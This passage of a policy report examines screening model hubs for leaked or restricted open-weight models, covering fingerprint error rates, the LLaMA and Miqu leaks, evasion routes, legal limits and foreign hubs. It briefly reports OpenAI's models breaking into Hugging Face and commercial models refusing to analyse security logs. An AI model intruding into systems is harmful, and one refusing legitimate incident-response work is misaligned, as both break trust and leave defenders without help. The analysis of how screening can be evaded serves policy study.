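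The table of error rates gives a rough threshold for when to hold every match. At a 1% false positive rate, the hub would hold about 115 lawful models for each real derivative, so holding every match would make sense only if leaving one derivative online during the review did at least 115 times as much harm as blocking one lawful model. The derivative would have to do about 11 times as much harm at a 0.1% rate, and only about an eighth as much at 0.001%.

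For a dangerous model that has just leaked, the harm could easily be more than 115 times as great, so the hub should hold matches first and review them within a day or two. For Qwen or another model that a government restricts after publication, one more day online would make little difference, because people could get the same weights elsewhere. The hub could leave those uploads available until a reviewer confirms the match.

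A hub's response should also depend on how long the flagged model has been online. The hub can hold a new upload before anyone depends on it, and most developers could tolerate a day's wait. If a model has been online for a year, most people who wanted it probably already have it, and hundreds of other projects may rely on the hub's copy. In that case, the hub should contact the uploader and finish the review before blocking the model, unless it matches a newly listed and unusually dangerous one.

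## How much would screening miss because models are run or shared privately?

Screening would miss a lot, though nobody has measured how much. Copies of leaked models have stayed available after takedown requests, and a model with 70 billion weights can run on a single high-end graphics card, where no platform can see it. Models with trillions of weights need machines that few people own, so their users depend more on companies that could screen. On plausible assumptions, screening would at first stop about half the people trying to use a model of either size, but many more of those stopped would find another way to run the smaller model than the larger one.

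### Routes that avoid the platforms

Someone who has a model can give the files directly to a colleague. People can also share it peer-to-peer, where users' computers pass pieces of the files to one another and no central site holds them. A company or a group of hobbyists can run a copy on a private server for its members. Anyone who downloaded a model before a government listed it can keep running it at home.

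Hubs count their own downloads, but nobody counts how often people run or share models privately, so the available evidence is indirect. The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, notes that people can run copies on private systems beyond monitoring. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, according to Casper and colleagues. Automated systems probably made many of those downloads, some of them repeatedly. But if only one in 1,000 became a copy that somebody was willing to share, each month would add 3,000 possible sources, whereas a newly stolen model may start with one.

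### LLaMA, 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers it had approved. On 3 March a link to a peer-to-peer download appeared on the forum 4chan, and the same day someone proposed adding the link to Meta's documentation on GitHub. The next day someone made a similar proposal to add links to copies on Hugging Face.

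Meta asked Hugging Face to remove those copies on 6 March, and Hugging Face complied. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, cautioned users against uploading the weights, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Meta told Vice it still thought that sharing models with approved researchers struck the right balance between responsibility and openness.

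Two weeks later a contractor acting for Meta complained to GitHub about a repository containing a script that downloaded LLaMA from elsewhere. Other users had made copies of the repository, known as forks. The contractor stated in Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) that, based on a sample, most or all of the forks also infringed Meta's rights. GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories.

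Both platforms did what Meta asked, but the model remained easy to get. CyberScoop reported that people could download it through various torrents, a common form of peer-to-peer sharing.

With automatic screening, Hugging Face could have caught new uploads of LLaMA without waiting for Meta to find them and send a request. Screening would not have caught the GitHub repository, which held a script but no weights, or the link on 4chan. A platform would need to search for links and scripts separately, and the torrents would have kept working even then.

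Keeping LLaMA off the hubs became much less important on 18 July, four and a half months after the leak, when Meta released the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for most commercial uses.

### Miqu, 2024

The leak of Mistral's Miqu model went differently because Mistral did not try to contain it. An anonymous user uploaded the model to Hugging Face around 28 January 2024, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. People noticed that the model used Mistral's prompt format and scored close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one test. Another user soon posted an unquantised version.

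Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the files were a watermarked copy of an old model, which the company had retrained from Llama 2 for a few early customers. He suggested that the uploader credit Mistral but did not demand a takedown.

One user did ask Hugging Face to remove the model, arguing in a discussion headed *Ethical issue(s)* that leaving it up would set a dangerous precedent and discourage companies from contributing to the hub. Others replied that they would upload it again or share it by torrent. Hugging Face left it up, and in April 2025 the original page, miqudev's *miqu-1-70b*, still offered all three quantised versions.

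Miqu's derivatives lasted even longer. In August 2026 Hugging Face still hosted wolfram's *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, which is described as containing leaked weights. It also hosted *miquliz 120b GGUF*, a merge of Miqu with another model, labelled as based on a leaked asset. The first had 28 downloads in the previous month and the second had five. A text search for "leaked" would have found both.

Miqu shows what a screener might face two years after a leak, but not whether a takedown would have worked, because Mistral never requested one. The creator of miqu-1-103b stacked layers 1 to 40, 21 to 60 and 41 to 80 of the leaked model, making a model with 120 layers instead of 80. modelDNA would probably have missed it because of the extra layers, while GhostSpec might have caught it. Whoever compiled the list would also have needed to account for Llama 2, or the entry for Miqu could have matched lawful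 models built on the same base.

### What it takes to run a model at home

To run a model at normal speed, a computer needs to hold its weights in fast memory. Eight bits make one byte, so the memory needed for the weights is

*number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8*

At four bits per weight, 70 billion weights take up 35 gigabytes and a trillion take up 500. The Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory. The table shows how many H100s it would take to hold the weights alone.

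| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest LLaMA | 7 billion | 3.5 GB | 1 |
| Miqu | 70 billion | 35 GB | 1 |
| A trillion-weight model | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 |

*Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports the size of Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI.

Real files are somewhat larger than the formula's estimate. Miqu's four-bit version takes up 41.4 gigabytes, or about 4.7 bits per weight, because quantised formats also store scaling factors and usually keep some weights at higher precision.

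The model also needs working memory, mostly for the keys and values that its attention layers keep for every token of the conversation. A model of Miqu's design has 80 layers, each with eight sets of keys and values, and each key or value is 128 numbers long. At two bytes per number, one token takes

*2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes ≈ 328 kilobytes*

A conversation of 32,768 tokens, the longest Miqu's derivatives were set up to handle, would therefore take about 10.7 gigabytes. With the weights, the total is 52 gigabytes, which still fits on one H100. The smallest LLaMA would fit on many gaming cards.

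Kimi K3 would need three servers with eight H100s each, since two have only 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. Newer chips have more memory, so fewer would be needed. Some software can also keep part of a model in a computer's ordinary memory and run it slowly. But most people who wanted to use such a model at a reasonable speed would have to rent machines or use an inference host.

Sharing a model's files is much easier than running the model. Over a home connection of 100 megabits per second, Miqu's four-bit version would take about 55 minutes to download and Kimi K3 about 31 hours. Thousands of people could therefore keep copies of a very large model that they can't practically run, and any of them could pass it to someone with better hardware.

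Users who need a data centre can sometimes avoid screening too. An inference host can check the weights it loads, but a company that only rents out machines may not be able to. Amazon, for example, has removed its own access to the machines it rents out. A thief who can afford to rent three servers could run a stolen model on them almost as privately as at home.

### A rough estimate of coverage

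Suppose a thief leaks Heron, the fictional controlled model, and the main hubs and inference hosts start screening for it. The share of would-be users whom screening stops is the sum, over all the routes they might take, of

*share of users on the route × chance that the route is screened × chance that screening detects the model*

The table shows this calculation for a Heron with 70 billion weights and for one as large as Kimi K3. All the percentages are assumptions, since nobody has measured them. The 90% detection rate is roughly what two tests in a row would achieve if each found 95% of derivatives. Inference hosts are less likely to be screened because some would be outside the law's reach.

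| Route | Screened | Detected | Users, 70 billion | Stopped, 70 billion | Users, 2.8 trillion | Stopped, 2.8 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large hub | 90% | 90% | 60% | 48.6% | 10% | 8.1% |
| Inference host | 70% | 90% | 10% | 6.3% | 70% | 44.1% |
| Direct or peer-to-peer transfer | 0% | n/a | 25% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Private server | 0% | n/a | 5% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Total | | | 100% | 54.9% | 100% | 52.2% |

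Total coverage is similar for the two models, but it depends on different companies. If inference hosts did not screen, coverage would fall to 49% for the smaller model and 8% for the larger one. A government worried about very large models should therefore start with the hosts, even though hubs get more attention.

Evasion would also lower the estimate. If people altered their copies well enough to halve the detection rate, both totals would halve, to about 27% and 26%. If half of the smaller model's hub users had downloaded it before the government listed it, coverage would start at about 31%. Such early downloading is more likely for an open model that a government restricts after publication than for a leaked one.

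So far the calculation assumes that people give up when a platform blocks them, but many would not. Someone who can't find the smaller Heron on a hub needs only one private copy and one graphics card, so perhaps 60% of those blocked would eventually get it another way. Screening would then stop only 22% of the smaller model's would-be users. Someone who loses hosted access to the larger Heron has to find several servers or a host that doesn't screen. If 20% of those blocked managed that, screening would still stop 42% of the larger model's would-be users.

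These figures are illustrative, and coverage would be 26% if half of the larger model's users found another host. But the hardware is a good reason to expect a lasting difference between the two models.

### Whether partial coverage is worth having

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes a general ban on open models but wants to ban those that fail a safety assessment. MacCarthy argues that Americans would have to get a banned model from a site like Hugging Face or run it on a cloud company's servers, and that US law can reach both. The model would still circulate illegally, but ordinary companies would not want to seek it out. Governments ban guns and child pornography for the same reason, although some people break those laws.

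People could get LLaMA by torrent and run it at home, without going through a model hub or cloud host. They would be more likely to need one for a model of Kimi K3's size.

MacCarthy quotes the opposing view from the reporter Tony Peng, who says that weights spread around the world within minutes of publication, so a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers. Those users can have good reasons to run a model themselves. Lawfare describes a company that investigated a cyberattack with a self-hosted open-weight model, which helped it do in hours what would usually take days without sending sensitive data outside the company. Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed the industry letter against broad restrictions. Many of them make money from open models, but the restrictions would still burden their customers.

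Removing copies from platforms has not made popular models disappear, which supports Peng on one point. Microsoft also failed to remove WizardLM 2, which it published in April 2024 and deleted a few hours later because it had missed a required toxicity test. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face.

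But all three models also appeared on Hugging Face within days, and Miqu's leaker posted it there first. People who wanted to spread these models evidently thought a large hub was worth using, even when they had other ways to share. Screening would have closed off that convenient route if the developer had supplied a fingerprint in time.

Nobody measured how many people gave up on LLaMA after Hugging Face removed it, so we can't tell from that case how much such removals reduce use. The deepfake models that moved from Civitai to Hugging Face are also weak evidence, because their users could go to another large hub. A better test would compare a leaked model's downloads, hosted use and number of torrent sharers before and after several hubs blocked it at once.

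The people who give up are also likely to be the least determined, so stopping 42% of would-be users could reduce the danger from a skilled criminal group by much less than 42%. But the extra inconvenience could do a lot to reduce careless use by thousands of ordinary people, as with image generators that undress their subjects.

Screening for a leaked closed model seems a reasonable trade-off. Few people have a lawful reason to upload one, so most of the burden would come from false matches and short delays. The case for screening is much weaker for a published model such as Qwen, which many companies use lawfully.

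### How long blocking a leaked model would matter

Even perfect screening would keep a leaked model's abilities scarce only until somebody published an equally capable model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this delay by finding, for each major open-weight model, the first public closed model that had scored as high on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

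Anthropic released Fable 5, the subject of the June order, on 9 June. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher on Raschka's index, came out on 4 November. If a thief had taken Fable 5's weights on its release day, blocking them would have kept that level of general ability out of circulation for at most 148 days. If the theft had happened two months later, about three months would have been left.

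The delay is longer for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026, compared with the average of four months for general ability that the research group had found in May. AISI tested an earlier open model, GLM-5.2, and found it four months behind on short hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on a simulated attack on a company's network. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

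AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare. People with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download an equally capable model. A leak would shorten that time, and screening could restore some of it. Six months is long enough for many companies to install important security updates, so even a temporary block could be valuable.

A laboratory's unreleased models may be further ahead than the public ones in these comparisons, so blocking one could matter for longer. But hardware becomes less of an obstacle with time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the best models from a year earlier or less. If that continues, someone blocked from running the very large Heron could run something equally capable at home about a year after its release, and screening for Heron would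 by then do little good.

A government could extend the useful period by restricting new open models that reach the same level, but those models would have many more lawful users. This time limit doesn't apply to generators made for child abuse images, because an old one can still produce illegal pictures when much better lawful models exist. Hubs should therefore keep these generators' fingerprints on the list indefinitely.

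## What legal limits would screening meet, and can it reach foreign platforms?

Hubs may screen models voluntarily in the United States, the European Union and Britain, but the obstacles to making screening compulsory differ in each. EU law bans general monitoring, although the EU's highest court has allowed orders to look for specific material. American courts have not decided whether model weights are speech. Western governments have few ways to make a Chinese hub remove a model that Beijing wants people to use, and Washington and Beijing have not agreed on a list of controlled models.

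### What hosts already have to do

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Act protects websites from most lawsuits over information that other people provide. It also protects a site that removes material in good faith, so Hugging Face could start screening without much legal risk. Weights that a user uploads seem to be "information" in the ordinary sense, but no court appears to have ruled on the question. An inference host has a weaker defense because its own machines produce the answers, so a plaintiff could argue that the host helped create them.

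Section 230 has exceptions for federal criminal law and for intellectual property. Deliberately breaking export law is a crime, so a hub that knowingly distributed a controlled model could face prosecution. The intellectual property exception would be of limited use. The developer of Heron, the fictional controlled model, would probably call the stolen weights a trade secret, but Congress specified in 2016 that the federal trade secrets law does not count as an intellectual property law under other statutes. A copyright claim would avoid that problem, but nobody knows whether a company can hold copyright in numbers that a training program produced.

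Compulsory screening could also conflict with the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. Courts generally treat a company as the government's agent if the government forces it to search. They have accepted evidence from voluntary scans for child sexual abuse images partly because American law does not make companies look for them. Scanning public uploads should cause little legal difficulty, since people can't expect privacy in a file they offer to everyone. A law that made companies scan private repositories, or the weights that customers import into Amazon's Bedrock, would be much easier to challenge.

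The EU's Digital Services Act protects a host from liability for illegal content if the host doesn't know about it, or acts quickly once it does. Illegal content includes any information whose distribution breaks EU law or a member state's law, so a model file would clearly count if such a law banned sharing the model. But Article 8 bars governments from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what users store.

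A reference list is hard to classify under that ban, because a hub has to check every upload to find the few that match. The EU's highest court decided two relevant cases under an earlier law with nearly the same wording. In 2012 it rejected an order that would have made the social network Netlog filter all its users' files for works in a music society's catalogue, indefinitely and at Netlog's expense. In 2019 it let Austrian courts order Facebook to remove copies of a post insulting a politician. The order could also cover posts with essentially the same message, as long as Facebook could find them automatically without making its own assessment.

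A short list of named models looks more like the Austrian case, since the authority has already decided that each model is illegal. The comparison is strongest for exact and quantised copies. It is weaker for a fine-tune that might descend from either Heron or Osprey, the fictional public model Heron came from, because someone at the hub would have to weigh the evidence. The court also held in 2022 that a copyright filter would be unlawful if it could not adequately distinguish lawful uploads from unlawful ones. A fingerprint with a 1% false positive rate might fail that test. An EU law would be safer if it left uncertain matches to the authority.

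Ofcom, the regulator under Britain's Online Safety Act, already expects some services to compare images with lists of known abuse material. The Act's definition of content includes "data of any description", which would cover model weights. But its test for illegal content refers to words, images, speech or sounds, and a weights file is not obviously any of these. A court might still apply the test to a model built to generate child abuse images, since possessing such a model is a crime. A model restricted only by export law would probably fall outside the Act, which covers a list of priority offences and other offences against individuals.

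| | Does the law cover model files? | Could a government require screening against a list? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Probably, but untested | It would need a new law, which would face free-speech and search challenges |
| European Union | Yes, if some law makes sharing the model illegal | Probably for named models and close copies, less clearly for other derivatives |
| Britain | They are content, but the test for illegality fits them poorly | Perhaps for abuse generators, but other models would need a new law |

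### Are weights speech?

An American law that kept listed models off hubs would almost certainly face a First Amendment challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections either way.

A challenger would start by arguing that weights express something. The best precedent is a case about encryption. In the 1990s the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, share the source code for an encryption algorithm called Snuffle or a paper describing it. As Lawfare recounts, a district court held that both were speech. An appeals court agreed in 1999 but withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court could decide.

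Programmers can read source code to learn how an algorithm works, but someone who opened a weights file would see billions of numbers and learn almost nothing about what the model might write. Another article in Lawfare argues that language models nevertheless have a clear claim to be "pure speech", because they are models of expressive activity, though it accepts that the point is contestable. If a court agreed, the government would have to show that it had a compelling reason for the ban and had restricted no more speech than necessary.

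Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that ChatGPT's answers are hard to treat as messages from one human to another, since it may answer that Paul is the best Beatle even if everybody at OpenAI disagrees. But the article does not rule out all First Amendment protection for weights and outputs. That seems right, and protection may depend on who is publishing. A researcher who posts weights so that others can check an experiment is communicating with colleagues, while a thief who posts Heron is expressing much less.

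Even if weights are speech, the government may be able to regulate what they do. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court accepted that computer code is speech, but it applied a more lenient test because the law targeted the program's function. Under that test, the government needs a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and it must not restrict much more speech than necessary. A ban on a model that can break into power companies' networks would have a fair chance of passing, while a ban on one that repeats the Chinese government's opinions would probably fail.

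American readers would keep their First Amendment protection even if a model came from abroad. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Hugging Face or its American users could sue, but Z.ai, in Beijing, probably could not, because the court has held that foreign organisations abroad have no First Amendment rights.

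The challenger would also have to show that the government was responsible for the blocking, since the First Amendment doesn't restrict private companies. An official request can be enough to show this. In the 1950s and 1960s, a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people, and police officers visited to ask what the distributors had done about them. The Supreme Court held in 1963 that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though the commission had no power to punish anyone. A court could also rule against a government that sent hubs an unofficial list of models and hinted at consequences.

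If a court accepted all this, the law might still survive with good procedures. The Supreme Court set out the main ones in 1965, in a case about a board that licensed films in Maryland. A censor must decide within a short, fixed time, and to keep a film off the screen it must go to court and prove its case. The court must then decide promptly. For models, Congress could add published criteria for listing and limit how long a hub may hold an upload. These safeguards would burden the government little if courts decided that weights are not speech, which is a good practical argument for Vagle's position.

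The Trump administration's current approach lacks the most basic of these safeguards. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a de facto licensing system for AI models. The administration had not released the framework by mid-October, and outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it let companies share models with foreign governments. Developers cannot easily challenge criteria they have not seen, and a hub could not use unseen criteria to compile a reference list.

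### Export controls after publication

American export rules generally do not cover software or technology that someone has published without limits on further sharing, so export law is an awkward basis for removing a published model. Officials could still use it at the kind of chokepoints Khawam has in mind.

That approach is most convincing when people need something besides the model file that officials can restrict. Officials can't recall a copy of Kimi K3 from somebody's hard drive, but they can restrict the chips it needs to run at normal speed. They don't have that option with a small model that runs on a gaming card.

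Hosted access is a more doubtful chokepoint because the government may lack the legal power to control it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the June letter to Anthropic unprecedented, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog disputes the letter's legal basis. Fable 5's users never saw the weights, and the essay cites a 2016 rule in which the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that even seeing an item briefly does not necessarily count as a release of technology.

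Screening would also need a different legal instrument from the June letter, which officials sent to Anthropic about its own models. Such a letter binds only the company that receives it. If Fable 5's weights had leaked that month, the letter would not have required Hugging Face to look for them. The Commerce Department would have had to write to each hub or publish a rule.

Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* is more sceptical of chokepoints, arguing that export controls can delay competitors but can no longer determine who leads in AI, because open weights spread through developers in every country. The argument mainly concerns economic leadership, and a delay too short to affect who leads could still help security.

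### Chinese hubs and Chinese models

The best-known Chinese hub is ModelScope, which Alibaba launched in 2022 with the China Computer Federation. In mid-2025 Alibaba said it had more than 70,000 models and 16 million users. That was far fewer models than Hugging Face had, but one reliable download site is enough to keep a controlled model available. Smaller Chinese hubs include OpenCSG and one run by Gitee, a Chinese counterpart to GitHub. People in mainland China have had trouble reaching Hugging Face since 2023, so they have reason to use these hubs instead.

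Chinese hubs have stricter duties than Western ones. China's Cybersecurity Law requires them to check who their users are. When they find banned information, they have to stop it from spreading, keep records and report it to the authorities. Rules from 2023 also make companies responsible for what their generative AI services produce for the Chinese public. ModelScope could therefore probably start screening against a list quickly if the Chinese government ordered it to, but it has no comparable reason to follow a list from the US government.

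Many people get Chinese models from Hugging Face, an American company. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*, reports that Chinese models made up 41% of the site's downloads over the year to August 2026, the largest share of any country. Downloads do not measure use, but the figure shows that Washington has some influence over how Chinese models spread, and how disruptive a broad ban would be. Just Security counts over 200,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. If all of them are on Hugging Face, they make up about 6% of its public models.

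The Chinese government has not decided how open it wants Chinese AI models to be. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for both openness in AI and better protection against losing control of it. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) interprets this as an unresolved tension rather than a decision in favor of open weights. The government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 but did not, so officials evidently considered the risks acceptable.

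Webster does not expect fear of dissidents to persuade Chinese officials to restrict open models, because people in China must verify their identity to reach a large audience online, and running the best models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible reason for officials to act. Restrictions would also mean giving up benefits, since open models attract investors and foreign customers to companies that lack enough chips to serve everyone themselves.

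*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. If Beijing adopted them, Chinese officials might want American hubs to remove Chinese models that developers had already published. Hugging Face would then face the question of whether Chinese controls apply to an American platform.

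### Pressure on a foreign hub

The EU and Britain apply their rules to foreign services with users in their territory, but collecting a fine from those services can be difficult. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, the American forum where the first LLaMA link had appeared, £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in an American court, arguing that British law didn't apply to it. A Chinese hub with no staff or assets in Britain could be even harder to reach.

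Uren thought the Trump administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. But a listing would not make ModelScope delete anything. Financial sanctions from the US Treasury would be stronger, since Americans could no longer do business with the company and many foreign banks would avoid it. A small hub might give in, but ModelScope's owner, Alibaba, has enormous retail and cloud businesses. Sanctioning it over one model would be far out of proportion and would hurt many of its customers abroad.

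The main American sanctions law also prevents the president from restricting trade in "information or informational materials". Federal judges relied on that exception in 2020 when they blocked the first attempt to ban TikTok. Nobody has tested in court whether the exception covers model weights, but a hub's lawyers would surely argue that it does.

Chip controls would have almost no effect on a foreign hub, because a hub mostly stores and sends files, which takes no advanced chips. The 2.56 petabytes of GGUF models on Hugging Face would fit on about 130 hard drives of 20 terabytes each, and Kimi K3's four-bit weights would fit on one with plenty of space left. Chip controls could limit how many customers a foreign inference host can serve with a very large model, at least until the host gets enough Chinese chips. American cloud companies could also stop renting servers to a hub, forcing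 it to move elsewhere.

Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a site that breaks the Online Safety Act. The American law used against TikTok bars app stores and American hosting companies from serving certain apps controlled by foreign adversaries, but does not make internet providers block websites. Either approach would inconvenience casual users, but someone who can run a 70-billion-weight model would probably also know how to use a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from another country.

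Blocking all of ModelScope to stop one model would also cut people off from tens of thousands of lawful ones. A government could reasonably block a small site devoted to abuse generators, but blocking a general hub would be hard to justify.

### When one country lists a model that another promotes

Suppose a Chinese company publishes an open-weight model called Kingfisher, with 70 billion weights. American officials find that it can break into power companies' networks, and they add it to the list of controlled models. Chinese officials consider the finding exaggerated and keep promoting Kingfisher abroad. If Sharma (2026) is right in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that China gives models away to sell the technology around them, they have a commercial reason to do so.

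Hugging Face removes Kingfisher, but ModelScope keeps it. A hospital in Brazil downloads the model from ModelScope, fine-tunes it to summarise patients' notes and uploads the result to Hugging Face. The fingerprint correctly identifies a Kingfisher derivative, so Hugging Face blocks the upload. The hospital has broken no Brazilian law and can still publish the same file on ModelScope.

The foreign hub would also make the list less effective at home. Under the earlier assumptions about a model of this size, screening would initially stop about 55% of would-be users, mostly at hubs. If half of those blocked at a hub went to ModelScope instead, the share stopped would fall to about 31%, before counting any other workaround. For a model as large as Kimi K3, the same shift would lower the share only from 52% to 48%, because most of its users would need an inference host.

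Hugging Face could limit the conflict by blocking Kingfisher only in countries that had listed it, as YouTube does with some copyright claims. This would spare the Brazilian hospital and prevent one government from deciding what the whole world can download. But it would work worse for models than for music, since one person abroad can download the weights and pass them on to everybody else. A government that really believes a model is dangerous will therefore want a worldwide block.

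China could make the same demand. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained further to answer questions Chinese models avoid. Chinese officials could list that model and ask hubs to find its derivatives. The fingerprints would identify them just as well, and most Americans would rightly object if hubs blocked them worldwide.

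Even in the United States, people may disagree about whether a listed model does more harm than good. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face investigated with its own copy of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, because commercial American models had refused to process the logs. Stan reports that Hugging Face used the model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. If GLM-5.2 had been on an American list, Hugging Face would have had to block a model that its own security team needed.

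### What a shared list would require

An agreement between two governments could extend screening to foreign hubs for the models both want to restrict. They would need a common standard for listing models, preferably based on what a model can do or was built to do. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that Chinese models should face the same mandatory safety testing as any other. Beijing would accept a list based on such tests much more easily than one based on nationality, although each government would still want to check the other's results.

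Each country would then have to make the listed models illegal under its own law and decide which derivatives to ban. If American law covered every fine-tune and Chinese law covered only plain copies, people could keep publishing Kingfisher fine-tunes on ModelScope without breaking the agreement. The hubs would also need the same fingerprinting tools, or at least tools that had passed the same tests.

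Closed models pose another difficulty because a modelDNA fingerprint reveals the shape of the network, and Heron's developer might not want a rival government to see the design. The developer could keep the fingerprint private until Heron leaked, then send it to every hub within hours. By then, anyone with the leaked file would already know the design.

The governments would also have to check that hubs were complying, which they could do without access to computers in the other country. They could put the fingerprints of a few harmless models on the list and secretly upload altered copies to each other's hubs. If ModelScope caught 45 of 50 test uploads and Hugging Face caught 47, each government would have some evidence that the other's hub was screening.

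The United States and China are far from such an agreement. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's December column *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account called for AI to stay under human control. Voice of America reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, but the written statements released after the talks did not include this.

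None of these accounts mentions a shared list of models or duties for hubs. The incident channel is the most useful result for screening, because either government could use it to warn the other that a dangerous model had leaked. Models that generate child abuse images would be a sensible first category for a shared list, since neither government has any reason to promote them. A closed model leaked from one country might come next, though the other government could be tempted to keep a copy.

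### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the largest hub, may soon belong to Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips. Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy it for about $12.9 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia chips. As of 4 December, the purchase had not closed, and the companies still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026).

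The Justice Department is looking into Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face deal. Reuters, citing two unnamed people, reported that officials want to know whether Nvidia would gain control of a basic distribution point for AI and could use it against rivals (described in Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not those questions, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). An inquiry is an early step, and the department may well let the deal go ahead.

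Screening would give the hub's owner more power over competitors. Nvidia has published more than 500 models on Hugging Face, so as the hub's owner it would check rival developers' uploads as well as its own. If a false match held up a competitor's model, outsiders could not easily tell whether the delay was an honest mistake. TechSpot's *Nvidia closes in on $12.9 billion Hugging Face acquisition* (2026) reported concerns about the site's neutrality before the companies announced the deal.

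Nvidia's interests could also make screening too lax. The company sells chips to people who run open models, and Huang co-wrote Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the industry's open letter supporting those models. Nvidia would lose business if governments restricted many popular models. But it needs licences from the Commerce Department to sell advanced chips in some countries, so it might find it hard to refuse an informal request to remove a model. Hugging Face has much less at stake with that department today.

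To keep screening neutral, the owner should therefore not control the list or make the difficult decisions. A public authority could maintain the list, and independent reviewers could handle disputed matches. Hugging Face could also publish how long it holds uploads from Nvidia and from other developers, so that rivals could see whether their uploads were held longer. If the Justice Department approves the purchase with conditions, it could ask for these figures before any screening starts.
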